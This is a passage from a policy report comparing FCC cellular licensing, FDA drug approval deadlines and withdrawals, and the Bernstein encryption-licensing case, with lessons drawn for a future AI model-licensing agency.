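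The Communications Act let the FCC grant a licence without a hearing, but it had to offer the applicant one before refusing. The FCC argued that it had not refused Ashbacker a licence. The Court replied that Ashbacker's right to a hearing had become "an empty thing", because the company would have to displace a rival that already held the licence. When granting one genuine application would rule out another, the FCC must give both applicants a hearing before it grants either.

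Justice Frankfurter dissented. He thought the FCC had already compared the applications carefully, and that judges should not impose courtroom procedures on an agency when Congress had not. The majority left room for an exception by noting that the FCC had never found the public's need too urgent to wait for a hearing. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit upheld satellite licences issued without trial-type hearings because the public would benefit from rapid service.

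### Thirteen years of policy, then a paper hearing

Mobile telephones existed before cellular networks, but they shared so few channels that a customer in New York might wait years for service, according to the National Academies. A cellular network divides a city into small areas called cells and reuses frequencies in different cells, so it can serve many more people.

The FCC began looking for more mobile frequencies in 1968. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, dates workable cellular technology to the early 1970s. AT&T, which had invented the technology, argued that each city should have a single provider. Its potential rivals wanted AT&T excluded because cellular telephones might one day compete with AT&T's local telephone monopoly. The FCC favoured a single operator in 1974 and 1975, then settled on two per city in 1981. It reserved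 one licence for the local telephone company, known as the wireline carrier, and opened the second to other companies.

Telephone companies that served the same city could share the wireline licence through a partnership. The outsiders' licence attracted more competition. The FCC had considered using a lottery to break ties, but it chose a paper hearing because it thought the applicants' plans might differ in important ways.

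The D.C. Circuit's *Cellular Mobile Systems of Pennsylvania, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1985) describes how this worked in Pittsburgh. Applications for the 30 largest markets were all due on 7 June 1982, with supporting evidence attached, so that nobody could read a rival's plan and improve on it. In December, the FCC found all three Pittsburgh applicants technically and financially qualified. They filed written rebuttals in January 1983. The administrative law judge refused to order any exchange of documents, denied every request for cross-examination, and held one session, in April, to rule on objections to the evidence.

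She had to compare the applicants on three points. The most important was the area and population each would serve, and its estimate of demand. The second was how well each network could expand, and the third covered prices, staff and maintenance. She chose MCI in July. The commissioners had tried to keep to an eight-month schedule, but they confirmed her choice in March 1984, 21 months after the applications arrived.

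Pittsburgh was faster than most. In the 30 largest markets, an applicant waited an average of 752 days for a construction permit, according to *The Comparative Renewal Process* by Tollin and Kirk, telecommunications lawyers who were arguing against comparative hearings for licence renewals. The first 304 days passed before the FCC sent the applications to a hearing. The written evidence and the hearing itself took another 210 days, the judge's decision 92, and the commissioners' review 146. Cutting cross-examination could therefore shorten only part of the process.

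### Lotteries and auctions

The FCC received nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets, more than 350 for the next 30 and more than 550 for the 30 after that, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*. The FCC urged the applicants to settle, and many formed partnerships to share a licence. Congress had authorised lotteries for some licences in 1982, and in 1984 the FCC adopted them for every cellular market outside the top 30.

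FCC commissioner James Quello had supported the hearings. In *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1984), he wrote that the differences between the applicants in Pittsburgh and Chicago fully justified the judges' choices. But he thought a lottery was more acceptable for smaller markets, because their networks would need less expertise and money, and because nobody had yet applied "under false pretenses". An agency that changes its procedure midway may be unfair to companies that have already paid to prepare for the old one.

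A lottery also gave people a reason to apply even if they had no particular ability to run a network. By November 1985, boxes of applications lined the hallways of the FCC's headquarters, and the agency was looking for somewhere to store the thousands more it expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (1985). In 1987 the D.C. Circuit largely upheld the FCC's first distribution of cellular licences, as the court later recalled in *Committee for Effective Cellular Rules*.

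Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. By then companies held most cellular licences, so auctions mattered more for the next generation of mobile services. Under rules the FCC described, competing cellular applications filed on or after 26 July 1993 went to auction, while earlier ones for unserved areas went to a lottery.

In a 1997 report to Congress, the FCC compared the average time from application to award under the three methods (RCR Wireless, *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*). An FCC letter repeats the averages and gives the number of bidders.

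| Method | Use in cellular licensing | Number of applicants | FCC's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 30 largest markets | Nearly 200 applications, including wireline | 720 days |
| Lottery | All other markets, from 1984 | Over 350 applications for markets 31–60 and over 550 for markets 61–90; thousands more later | 412 days |
| Auction | Competing applications filed from 26 July 1993 | Over 1,800 qualified bidders in the first 14 auctions, for all services | 233 days |

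The three averages come from different years, so some of the difference may be due to the licences or to the FCC's growing experience, but auctions took about a third as long as hearings. Lotteries took more than a year on average, although drawing a winner takes almost no time, which suggests that handling applications and objections accounted for most of the wait.

### What the delay cost consumers

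Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much consumers lost because cellular service started late. He measured the loss in consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for a service and what they do pay. When a service is not on sale, people who would have bought it lose all of this surplus, whereas a price rise takes away only part of it.

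Hausman estimated willingness to pay from prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest markets from 1989 to 1993. He adjusted for income, population, commuting time and other factors, and used prices in other cities to help separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. He found a price elasticity of about −0.51, so a 1% rise in price reduced the number of subscribers by about half a percent.

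The harder step is to extend the demand curve up to the price at which nobody would subscribe, since no one has observed demand at such prices. For a low estimate, Hausman assumed a straight line. The yearly surplus is then

surplus = annual spending ÷ (2 × elasticity, ignoring the minus sign).

Subscribers spent about $24 billion a year, so the formula gives roughly $24 billion, close to his estimate of $24.2 billion (standard error $8.1 billion). Using a curved demand line raised the estimate to $49.8 billion (standard error $22.6 billion).

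Hausman then imagined that cellular service had started ten years earlier and was well established by 1983. In his main case, there were as many potential customers as in 1994, but prices were 50% higher and fewer of them subscribed. (His text also mentions a doubling of costs, but the calculation uses 50%.) The loss for 1983 alone was $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as strong. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

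Two economists published comments with the paper. Ariel Pakes doubted the statistical method but found the lower estimates, around $20 billion a year, believable. He also noted that Hausman had not considered whether the delay had any benefits. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, suggested that the delay may have helped competition, because each city might have had a monopoly instead of two competing networks if the FCC had acted in 1974 or 1975. A second network was worth having, although the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later warned that even two carriers might provide only limited competition.

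Rosston also thought the assumed price was too low. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, as in Hausman's calculations, the 1983 price comes to about $72 a month, well above the $49 an average subscriber later paid for the service itself. Far fewer people would probably have subscribed with handsets at that price, so $100 billion looks too high, but the delay was still very expensive under Hausman's more cautious assumptions. Neither man was a complete outsider, since Rosston worked for the agency under criticism and Hausman had testified for local telephone companies in another FCC dispute.

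### How much of the delay came from hearings

Comparative hearings can account for very little of the ten-year delay. The first applications for the 30 largest markets arrived in June 1982, and service began in Chicago in late 1983. Before the applications arrived, the FCC had spent most of the time deciding how many companies to license and whether AT&T could be one of them. Hausman blamed both the FCC's indecision and its licensing procedure, but attributed the delay of seven to ten years to indecision.

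The hearings mostly delayed competition. Wireline carriers usually started a year or two before their rivals, who could meanwhile resell the wireline service under their own names. Hausman found no lasting harm to competition from this head start. In Boston and Washington, however, regulators made the wireline carrier wait until its rival was ready, so a delay in licensing the rival left the whole city without service.

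Policy can delay a service for years even when no one is competing for a licence, as happened with voice messaging, a form of voicemail run by the telephone network. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer it as part of ordinary telephone service, and the court order that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering it too. They introduced it in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate. By 1994 it was worth about $1.27 billion a year to consumers. An AI agency could cause a similar delay if it began accepting applications before deciding how much risk to tolerate, and faster hearings would not help developers waiting for that decision.

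### Did the hearings choose better operators?

The Pittsburgh decision was very close. MCI proposed to cover 85.5% of the metropolitan area and 96.9% of its people, while the runner-up, Cellular Mobile Systems (CMS), proposed 78.4% and 95.5%. The commissioners reversed many of the judge's criticisms of CMS's network, but MCI still had a slight advantage on coverage and demand, which outweighed CMS's slight advantage on price structure. The court upheld the result because the FCC had explained its choice and had evidence for it, but that does not show that MCI was the better operator.

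In all but one of the later cases the court looked at, the applicant with the widest coverage won. A rule awarding the licence to that applicant would have produced almost the same results without months of argument over surveys. It might also have encouraged companies to promise more coverage than they could profitably build, but the hearings already did that to some extent.

The hearings also compared applicants on promises that the winner did not have to keep. A licensee could change its transmitter sites, number of cells and use of channels with little FCC involvement, as long as it did not change the boundaries of its service area. An AI agency would have the same problem if it approved a model because of the developer's planned safeguards but let the developer change them freely afterwards.

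Forecasts of demand were not a reliable guide either. CMS predicted 13,584 subscribers in Pittsburgh by the fifth year, and MCI predicted 6,800. The FCC preferred MCI's forecast because CMS could not explain how it had reached its number. That was a fair criticism of CMS's method, but the industry as a whole badly underestimated demand, so MCI's forecast may have been the less accurate one. AT&T had once expected about 1 million cellular subscribers nationally by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

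CMS also complained that the FCC had treated nearly identical proposals differently in Portland, Oregon. In Pittsburgh no applicant's expansion plan earned an advantage, but in Portland the FCC ranked every rival's plan above MCI's. The FCC said that the Portland networks were smaller and needed less expansion. The court accepted that the two results were not obviously inconsistent, but it did not have the full Portland record and left that case to be decided later.

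By 1996 the nonwireline carrier had overtaken the telephone company in many cities, with service packages that Hausman thought suited customers better. But those carriers had won their licences in different ways, including settlements and lotteries, so their success is only weak evidence that hearings chose good operators. A useful test would compare the prices and service of operators chosen by hearing with those of operators chosen by lottery in cities of similar size.

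When the FCC used lotteries, it no longer tried to choose the best applicant. A winner that did not want to run a network could sell the licence to a company that did, but this took time and the profit went to someone who had won by chance. The FCC later turned to auctions, which awarded licences to whoever would pay most, without comparing service plans. It argued that auctions quickly gave licences to those who valued them most and saved money that applicants would have spent competing for them.

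The Congressional Budget Office judged the auctions fast, efficient and cheap compared with hearings and lotteries, and estimated that licence sales under the 1993 law would raise $27 billion through 2002. A later GAO report found little or no negative effect on consumer prices, competition or the building of networks. GAO was less sure about the effect on small businesses, which might have trouble raising enough money to bid.

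### Why an AI licence is different

All three Pittsburgh applicants had passed the FCC's basic checks before the comparison began, so the worst likely outcome was a slightly inferior network for the city. An AI safety agency would decide whether a model was acceptable at all, and it could approve an unacceptable model or refuse an acceptable one. It could not leave that decision to a lottery, and the highest bidder in an auction might not have the safest model.

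*Ashbacker* would rarely apply to AI model licensing, because approving one company's model does not prevent the agency from approving another's. The rule could matter if Congress capped the number of licences or rationed something that developers need, such as computing power.

The companies in Pittsburgh also helped the FCC by submitting detailed criticisms of one another's surveys and network designs, which made it easier for the judge to manage without cross-examination. An AI agency might lack such help. Unless the agency paid for an opponent, a developer applying alone for a safety licence might face none, as happened at Kemmerer.

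## Drug approval on a written record, under deadlines

A company applying to sell a new drug in the United States usually has no rival or neighbour arguing against it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence almost entirely in writing. A company can ask for a formal hearing if the FDA refuses its drug, but these hearings are very rare. Since 1992 the FDA has worked to deadlines tied to the fees companies pay, so researchers have been able to study whether hurried approvals turn out worse.

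### From the first trial to a decision

The FDA began reviewing drugs before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that Congress gave the agency only 60 days to refuse a drug. If the FDA did nothing in that time, the company could start selling.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60-day review period started again. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew the application in March 1962. Later that year Congress reversed the default rule, so a company must now wait for the FDA's approval even if the agency takes longer than the 180 days the law allows. The company must also show that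 the drug works.

The default for clinical trials still favours the company. Before testing a drug on people, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which the agency can also impose later if patients fall ill. The first trials usually involve few people under close medical supervision, so a mistaken go-ahead does limited harm. An AI agency could use the same rule for releasing a model to a small group of testers, but not for publishing its weights.

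After the trials, the company files its application, which can run to 100,000 pages (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). FDA staff take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. Doctors, statisticians and chemists then examine the data, question the company and arrange inspections of its factories.

For some drugs, the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee hears from the company, the FDA's staff and the public at an open meeting, and usually votes. The vote does not bind the FDA. Nobody cross-examines witnesses as in a formal hearing, but the meeting lets outsiders question the evidence before the agency decides.

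If the FDA will not approve the drug, it sends a letter listing the problems. The company can fix them and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a formal hearing. Most companies prefer to fix the problems, which usually gets the drug on sale sooner. The FDA can deny a hearing if the company has not raised a genuine dispute of fact. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court accepted this kind of screening for drugs already on the market.

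In October 2018, Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied to sell its sleep drug Hetlioz as a treatment for jet lag. The FDA turned down the application in August 2019 and later refused Vanda's request for a hearing. In August 2025, nearly seven years after Vanda applied, the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA had not justified refusing the hearing and sent the case back to the agency to reconsider.

### Deadlines and fees

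By the 1980s, drug companies and patients' groups were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA agrees to goals for how quickly it will decide. The goal was at first 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, meaning one that offers a significant improvement or treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy. After 1997, the FDA cut the standard goal to 10 months. Since 2012, it has counted the time for wholly new drugs from the end of the 60-day check.

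The FDA aims to meet these goals for 90% of applications. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The average can exceed the goal partly because the FDA gets a new review deadline when a company fixes and resubmits its application.

The FDA has a strong reason to meet its deadlines, even though a missed deadline does not give the company an approval and the agency can meet its goal by sending a refusal. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that missing the goals could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff. A late decision is also obvious immediately, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and is hard to measure. An AI agency funded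 in this way would have the same incentive to put speed first.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first studied the deadlines' effect on drug safety in a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons and to receive a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

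Three FDA officials, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, replied that the data contained errors and that the association was not significant once they had corrected them. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion.

The 2012 study used a larger dataset and first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug that was still waiting was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen to about a twelfth of their peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

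Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs that companies submitted from 1993 onwards. They adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, and whether the drug had priority. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each event for drugs approved in the last two months with the odds for other drugs. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ranges for 2012 are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

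| Event after approval | 2008 study, as first published (95% range) | 2012 study (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.92 (1.5 to 32) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.27 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.54 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The ranges are very wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so the study gives some reason to think that approvals near a deadline are riskier but does not show how much riskier. The drugs approved near the deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts.

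It is also hard to show that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and need all the available time for the difficult ones, which would have had more safety problems even without a deadline. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that were similar on the characteristics they could measure, but they acknowledged that other differences might remain.

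Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from rushing the last steps of the review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and consults its outside advisers. FDA staff raised the same concern in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general. The researchers also found that the FDA sent fewer drugs to advisory committees after the deadlines began. The evidence that it skipped committees for the drugs closest to their deadlines was weaker, and statistically significant in only one of two models.

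The FDA's economists disputed this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that it left out obvious confounding factors and still contained data errors. When they corrected for both, the association was "neither robust nor statistically significant". FDA officials later examined more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or boxed warnings, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But companies had withdrawn only 11 of those drugs, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

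Cohen and his co-authors found a similar pattern without any formal deadline. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, almost twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In their sample from Europe and Asia, the share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. The December drugs did not seem more complex, and companies did not seem to have timed their applications for a December review.

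Cohen and colleagues concluded that regulators hurry to finish pending reviews. If that is right, abolishing formal deadlines would not end rushed approvals. They roughly estimated that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but side-effect reports are incomplete and depend on how many people take a drug. They also could not measure how many patients the same drugs had helped. Among other things, they suggested giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before final approval.

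### What patients gained from speed

Patients may also die while waiting for a slow review of a drug that works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the user-fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs companies later withdrew caused a loss of at most 56,000 years, even if the user-fee laws were to blame for every withdrawal and the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

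Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is therefore two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss, but the two estimates are not quite comparable. Philipson and colleagues calculated the benefit by converting the estimated economic value of earlier sales into years of life, not by counting patients whose lives the drugs had saved. Their estimate of the loss covered only withdrawn drugs, so it left out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

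They also evaluated the fees and deadlines together, and much of the gain may have come from having more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Their results are compatible with Carpenter's, since the programme could have helped patients overall even if some approvals near the deadline were careless. This suggests that an AI agency should hire enough reviewers before setting short deadlines.

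### Makena and the cost of slow withdrawal

Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company can start selling a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that it makes patients live longer or feel better. The company needs evidence of an earlier effect, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

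The FDA often learns more about these drugs after approving them. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the agency approved 52 new cancer drugs this way from 2011 to 2020 and later took safety action on 36 of them. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. These figures show why the FDA needs a way to act on later evidence, though without a comparison group they do not establish that accelerated approval was riskier than the ordinary route.

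Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011, based on a trial of 463 women. About 37% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who took a placebo. The FDA thought this would probably mean healthier babies, but wanted a larger trial to check.

That trial, of about 1,700 women, failed in March 2019. It found no meaningful improvement in the babies' health, and almost the same share of women gave birth before 35 weeks with the drug (11.0%) as without it (11.5%). In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and a year later the agency's drug centre formally proposed it.

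The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place on 17–19 October 2022. It argued that most women in the failed trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of early birth, so the drug might still help American women at higher risk. FDA staff answered that the data showed no clear benefit for any group. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ordered it on 6 April 2023.

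Makena therefore stayed on sale for four years after the failed trial. During that time women had weekly injections, with risks including blood clots and depression, although the best available evidence showed no benefit to their babies. The FDA took two years to get to a hearing that lasted three days. A company facing withdrawal earns money for as long as the process lasts, so it has less reason to want a quick decision than a company waiting for its first approval. An agency could therefore reasonably set shorter deadlines for withdrawing a licence than for granting one.

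The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard" to the public, but secretaries have almost never used this power. A drug that merely does not work probably would not qualify. An AI agency would need a provisional order it could issue on weaker evidence, with a short time limit to protect the developer.

A withdrawal with a hearing can go faster than Makena's did. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* compares Makena with Avastin, a cancer drug that received accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 and lost it in 2011. The FDA ordered Avastin's withdrawal 11 months after proposing it, with a two-day hearing in between.

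In December 2022, two months after the Makena hearing, Congress changed the law. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. If the FDA proposes to withdraw approval, the company no longer gets a hearing, but it can respond in writing, meet the commissioner or a deputy, and file a written appeal. The FDA must also take public comments and, if the company asks, consult an advisory committee that has not already considered the issue. The agency first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug.

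| Drug | Withdrawal proposed | Procedure | Final decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer use) | December 2010 | Two-day hearing | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena | October 2020 | Three-day hearing | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | July 2023 | Written appeal | February 2024 | 7 months |

Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so the company had less to gain from delay. Even seven months would be a long time for a dangerous AI model to stay available.

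### Approving changes in advance

The same 2022 law dealt with medical devices that change after approval. For example, the manufacturer of software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might want to retrain it on new scans every few months. Under the usual rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA review. The manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve specified future changes along with the device.

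In its guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, such as retraining the software to work with another brand of scanner. The manufacturer also sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The manufacturer can release an update without asking the FDA again if it passes the agreed tests. The approval does not cover updates that fail those tests or changes outside the plan.

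This works best for a device with a narrow purpose. The FDA can check whether stroke software still finds strokes, and the plan generally has to keep the device within its intended use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and training it for one may improve it at another. Retraining a model to write better code, for example, may also make it better at breaking into computers, and testing only its coding would miss that danger.

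Such plans could still work for some changes to frontier models. An agency could give advance approval to stronger filters for dangerous requests, repairs to security flaws, or small updates that keep the model below fixed limits on tests of dangerous abilities. Even a stronger filter would need testing, since it might block legitimate requests or open a new way around the safeguards. The developer should have to repeat all the safety tests after each update, not only those related to the planned change. A new training run, access to powerful new tools or an unexpected jump in ability would need a fresh decision.

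This would spare the agency many minor reviews but would not help with the most important releases. The agency would also have less to base a plan on than the FDA, which can write one for stroke software because doctors agree on what a stroke looks like and can check the software's answers against patients' diagnoses.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which offer selected companies a decision within one or two months of a complete application instead of 10 to 12. Companies qualify by serving goals such as meeting an urgent medical need, making drugs in the United States or lowering prices. They can submit much of the application early, and a group of senior reviewers from different specialities meets to discuss the evidence. The FDA named the first nine recipients in October 2025.

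The first approval came in December 2025, about two months after the application. It went to an American-made version of Augmentin XR, an antibiotic the FDA first approved in 2002. The approval was a useful test of the paperwork, but it did not test whether the agency can judge a new drug in two months.

Newer drugs have been harder to review so quickly. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed decisions on some voucher drugs after its scientists raised questions about safety or effectiveness. In February the agency declined to approve one of them, Disc Medicine's bitopertin, for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, and wanted to see the results of a further trial. These cases are mildly encouraging because they suggest reviewers could still miss a target date or refuse a drug when the evidence was too weak.

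It is too early to know whether the vouchers have made approvals less safe. Among accelerated cancer drugs that later had a safety action, the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The programme also gives officials more discretion over who gets a fast review. Some companies received vouchers alongside agreements with the Trump administration to lower their prices. Lower prices may be good for patients, but they have nothing to do with how long it takes to check a drug's safety. An AI agency with a fast track should choose models for it by how easy they are to assess or how urgently people need them.

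### When the agency asks for more evidence

Regulators often learn what evidence they need only after they have begun reviewing applications. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows how far a court will let them change their demands. The case concerned flavoured liquids for electronic cigarettes, which a company could sell only if it showed that doing so was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This meant weighing the benefit to adults who might give up smoking against the risk of attracting young people.

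Before the applications were due in September 2020, the FDA had suggested that companies might not need long-term studies. It had also said that their plans for keeping the products away from young people were critical. In 2021 it refused the applications of two small companies, faulting them for not providing a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or other strong evidence that their flavours helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. To save time, it had not evaluated their marketing plans.

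The Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies in January 2024, accusing the FDA of sending them on a "wild goose chase". The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in April 2025. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, an agency that changes its position must show that it is aware of the change, give good reasons, and consider how much people have relied on the old position. The Court found that the FDA had not changed its position on the scientific evidence. The agency had never promised in its guidance that weaker studies would be enough, and it could work out its standards case by case without writing a rule first.

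The FDA did not ask the Court to decide whether ignoring the companies' marketing plans was a mistake. It argued that reading them would have made no difference, and the justices sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit.

This ruling would help an AI agency, which will need to add tests as researchers discover new dangers. But it also rewards vague guidance, because the less an agency commits to, the harder it is for an applicant to prove that the agency changed its position. Vague guidance also makes it harder for developers to prepare. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to publish its required tests before applications open. The agency could then add tests during a review only if it explained what new danger they address and gave the developer time to respond.

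## Encryption export licences and the limits on licensing software

A law that requires authors to get a government permit before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the 1990s a mathematician used this rule to challenge the licences that the government required for publishing encryption software. AI developers could try the same argument against a licence to release a model. The argument would not work for a drug company, which loses sales while it waits for the FDA but cannot plausibly claim that the agency has censored it.

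### Seven years to publish a program

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to discuss it with other cryptographers and post it on the internet. Federal law treated strong encryption as a munition, and posting a program online counted as exporting it because people abroad could download it.

In June 1992 Bernstein sent the State Department his source code and papers explaining it, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the next year President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department.

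The new procedure had three serious gaps. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. The department could refuse any export it thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules defined neither term. An applicant could appeal within the department but could not ask a court to review the refusal. The rules also exempted printed matter, so Bernstein could have sent a book of his code abroad without a licence but needed one to put the same text online.

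In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ordered the government not to enforce them against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, but suspended the order two weeks later while the government appealed. The Ninth Circuit upheld her decision in May 1999, almost seven years after Bernstein first wrote to the State Department.

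### When the government may license speech

The rule against prior restraint grew out of English press licensing. Under the Printing Act of 1662, printers needed a licence and had to submit each work to an official, who could suppress it as heretical or seditious. The Supreme Court has since made it extremely hard for the US government to stop a publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

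In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. The case gives some support to restraints on extremely dangerous technical information, but one trial judge's order is a weak legal basis for a licensing system.

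Courts have been more willing to accept a permit system if it has procedural safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, although the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure could suppress lawful films through delay alone. It required three safeguards:

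- The censor must prove in court that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must last only for a specified brief period.
- The court must reach a prompt final decision.

The Court relaxed these requirements for some business licences in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned sex shops and adult cinemas. Dallas gave its police chief 30 days to issue a licence, but set no deadline for the inspections that other officials had to complete first. Six justices agreed that the city needed a firm time limit and prompt court review. Three of them would also have required the city to go to court and prove its case. The other three thought this unnecessary, because the city was not judging the content of any film or book and a business had good reason to sue for its licence.

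*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) created a larger exception. Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a content-neutral permit system, which regulates when, where or how people speak regardless of what they say, does not have to include the *Freedman* safeguards. Such a system must still have standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions.

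| Permit | Time limit | Grounds for refusal | Access to court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland films | None for the board's full process | Obscene, or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime | Exhibitor had to sue, with no promise of a quick ruling | Struck down, 1965 |
| Dallas adult businesses | 30 days, but none for inspections | Failed inspection and other listed grounds | No assurance of prompt review | Struck down in part, 1990 |
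| Chicago parks | 14 days, extendable to 28 | 13 listed grounds | State court, after an internal appeal | Upheld, 2002 |
| Encryption exports | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | National security or foreign policy | None | Struck down, 1999; opinion later withdrawn |

Lower courts still examine the procedural protections in licensing schemes. Judge Newsom (2025), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, upheld a Jacksonville licensing scheme for erotic dancers because its protections were sufficient. An AI licence could survive for the same reason, but only if Congress or the agency wrote such protections into the rules.

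### Two appeals courts on source code

Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein's case, had to decide whether source code was speech. The government argued that the First Amendment did not protect the code because it could make a computer do something. Fletcher replied that code is still expression even if a machine can also use it. She compared it with the equations mathematicians use, and called Bernstein's code "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language", according to *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

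She then applied *Freedman* and found that the encryption rules failed on time limits, standards and court review. Her holding covered only source code as cryptographers use it, and she wrote that much software was surely not expressive. One judge dissented, arguing that encryption code was mainly a tool.

The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999, as the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced. On 30 September Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a larger panel to rehear the case and withdrew the earlier opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing took place, so the larger panel never decided the question. Lawyers can still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but the withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit, so judges are free to ignore it.

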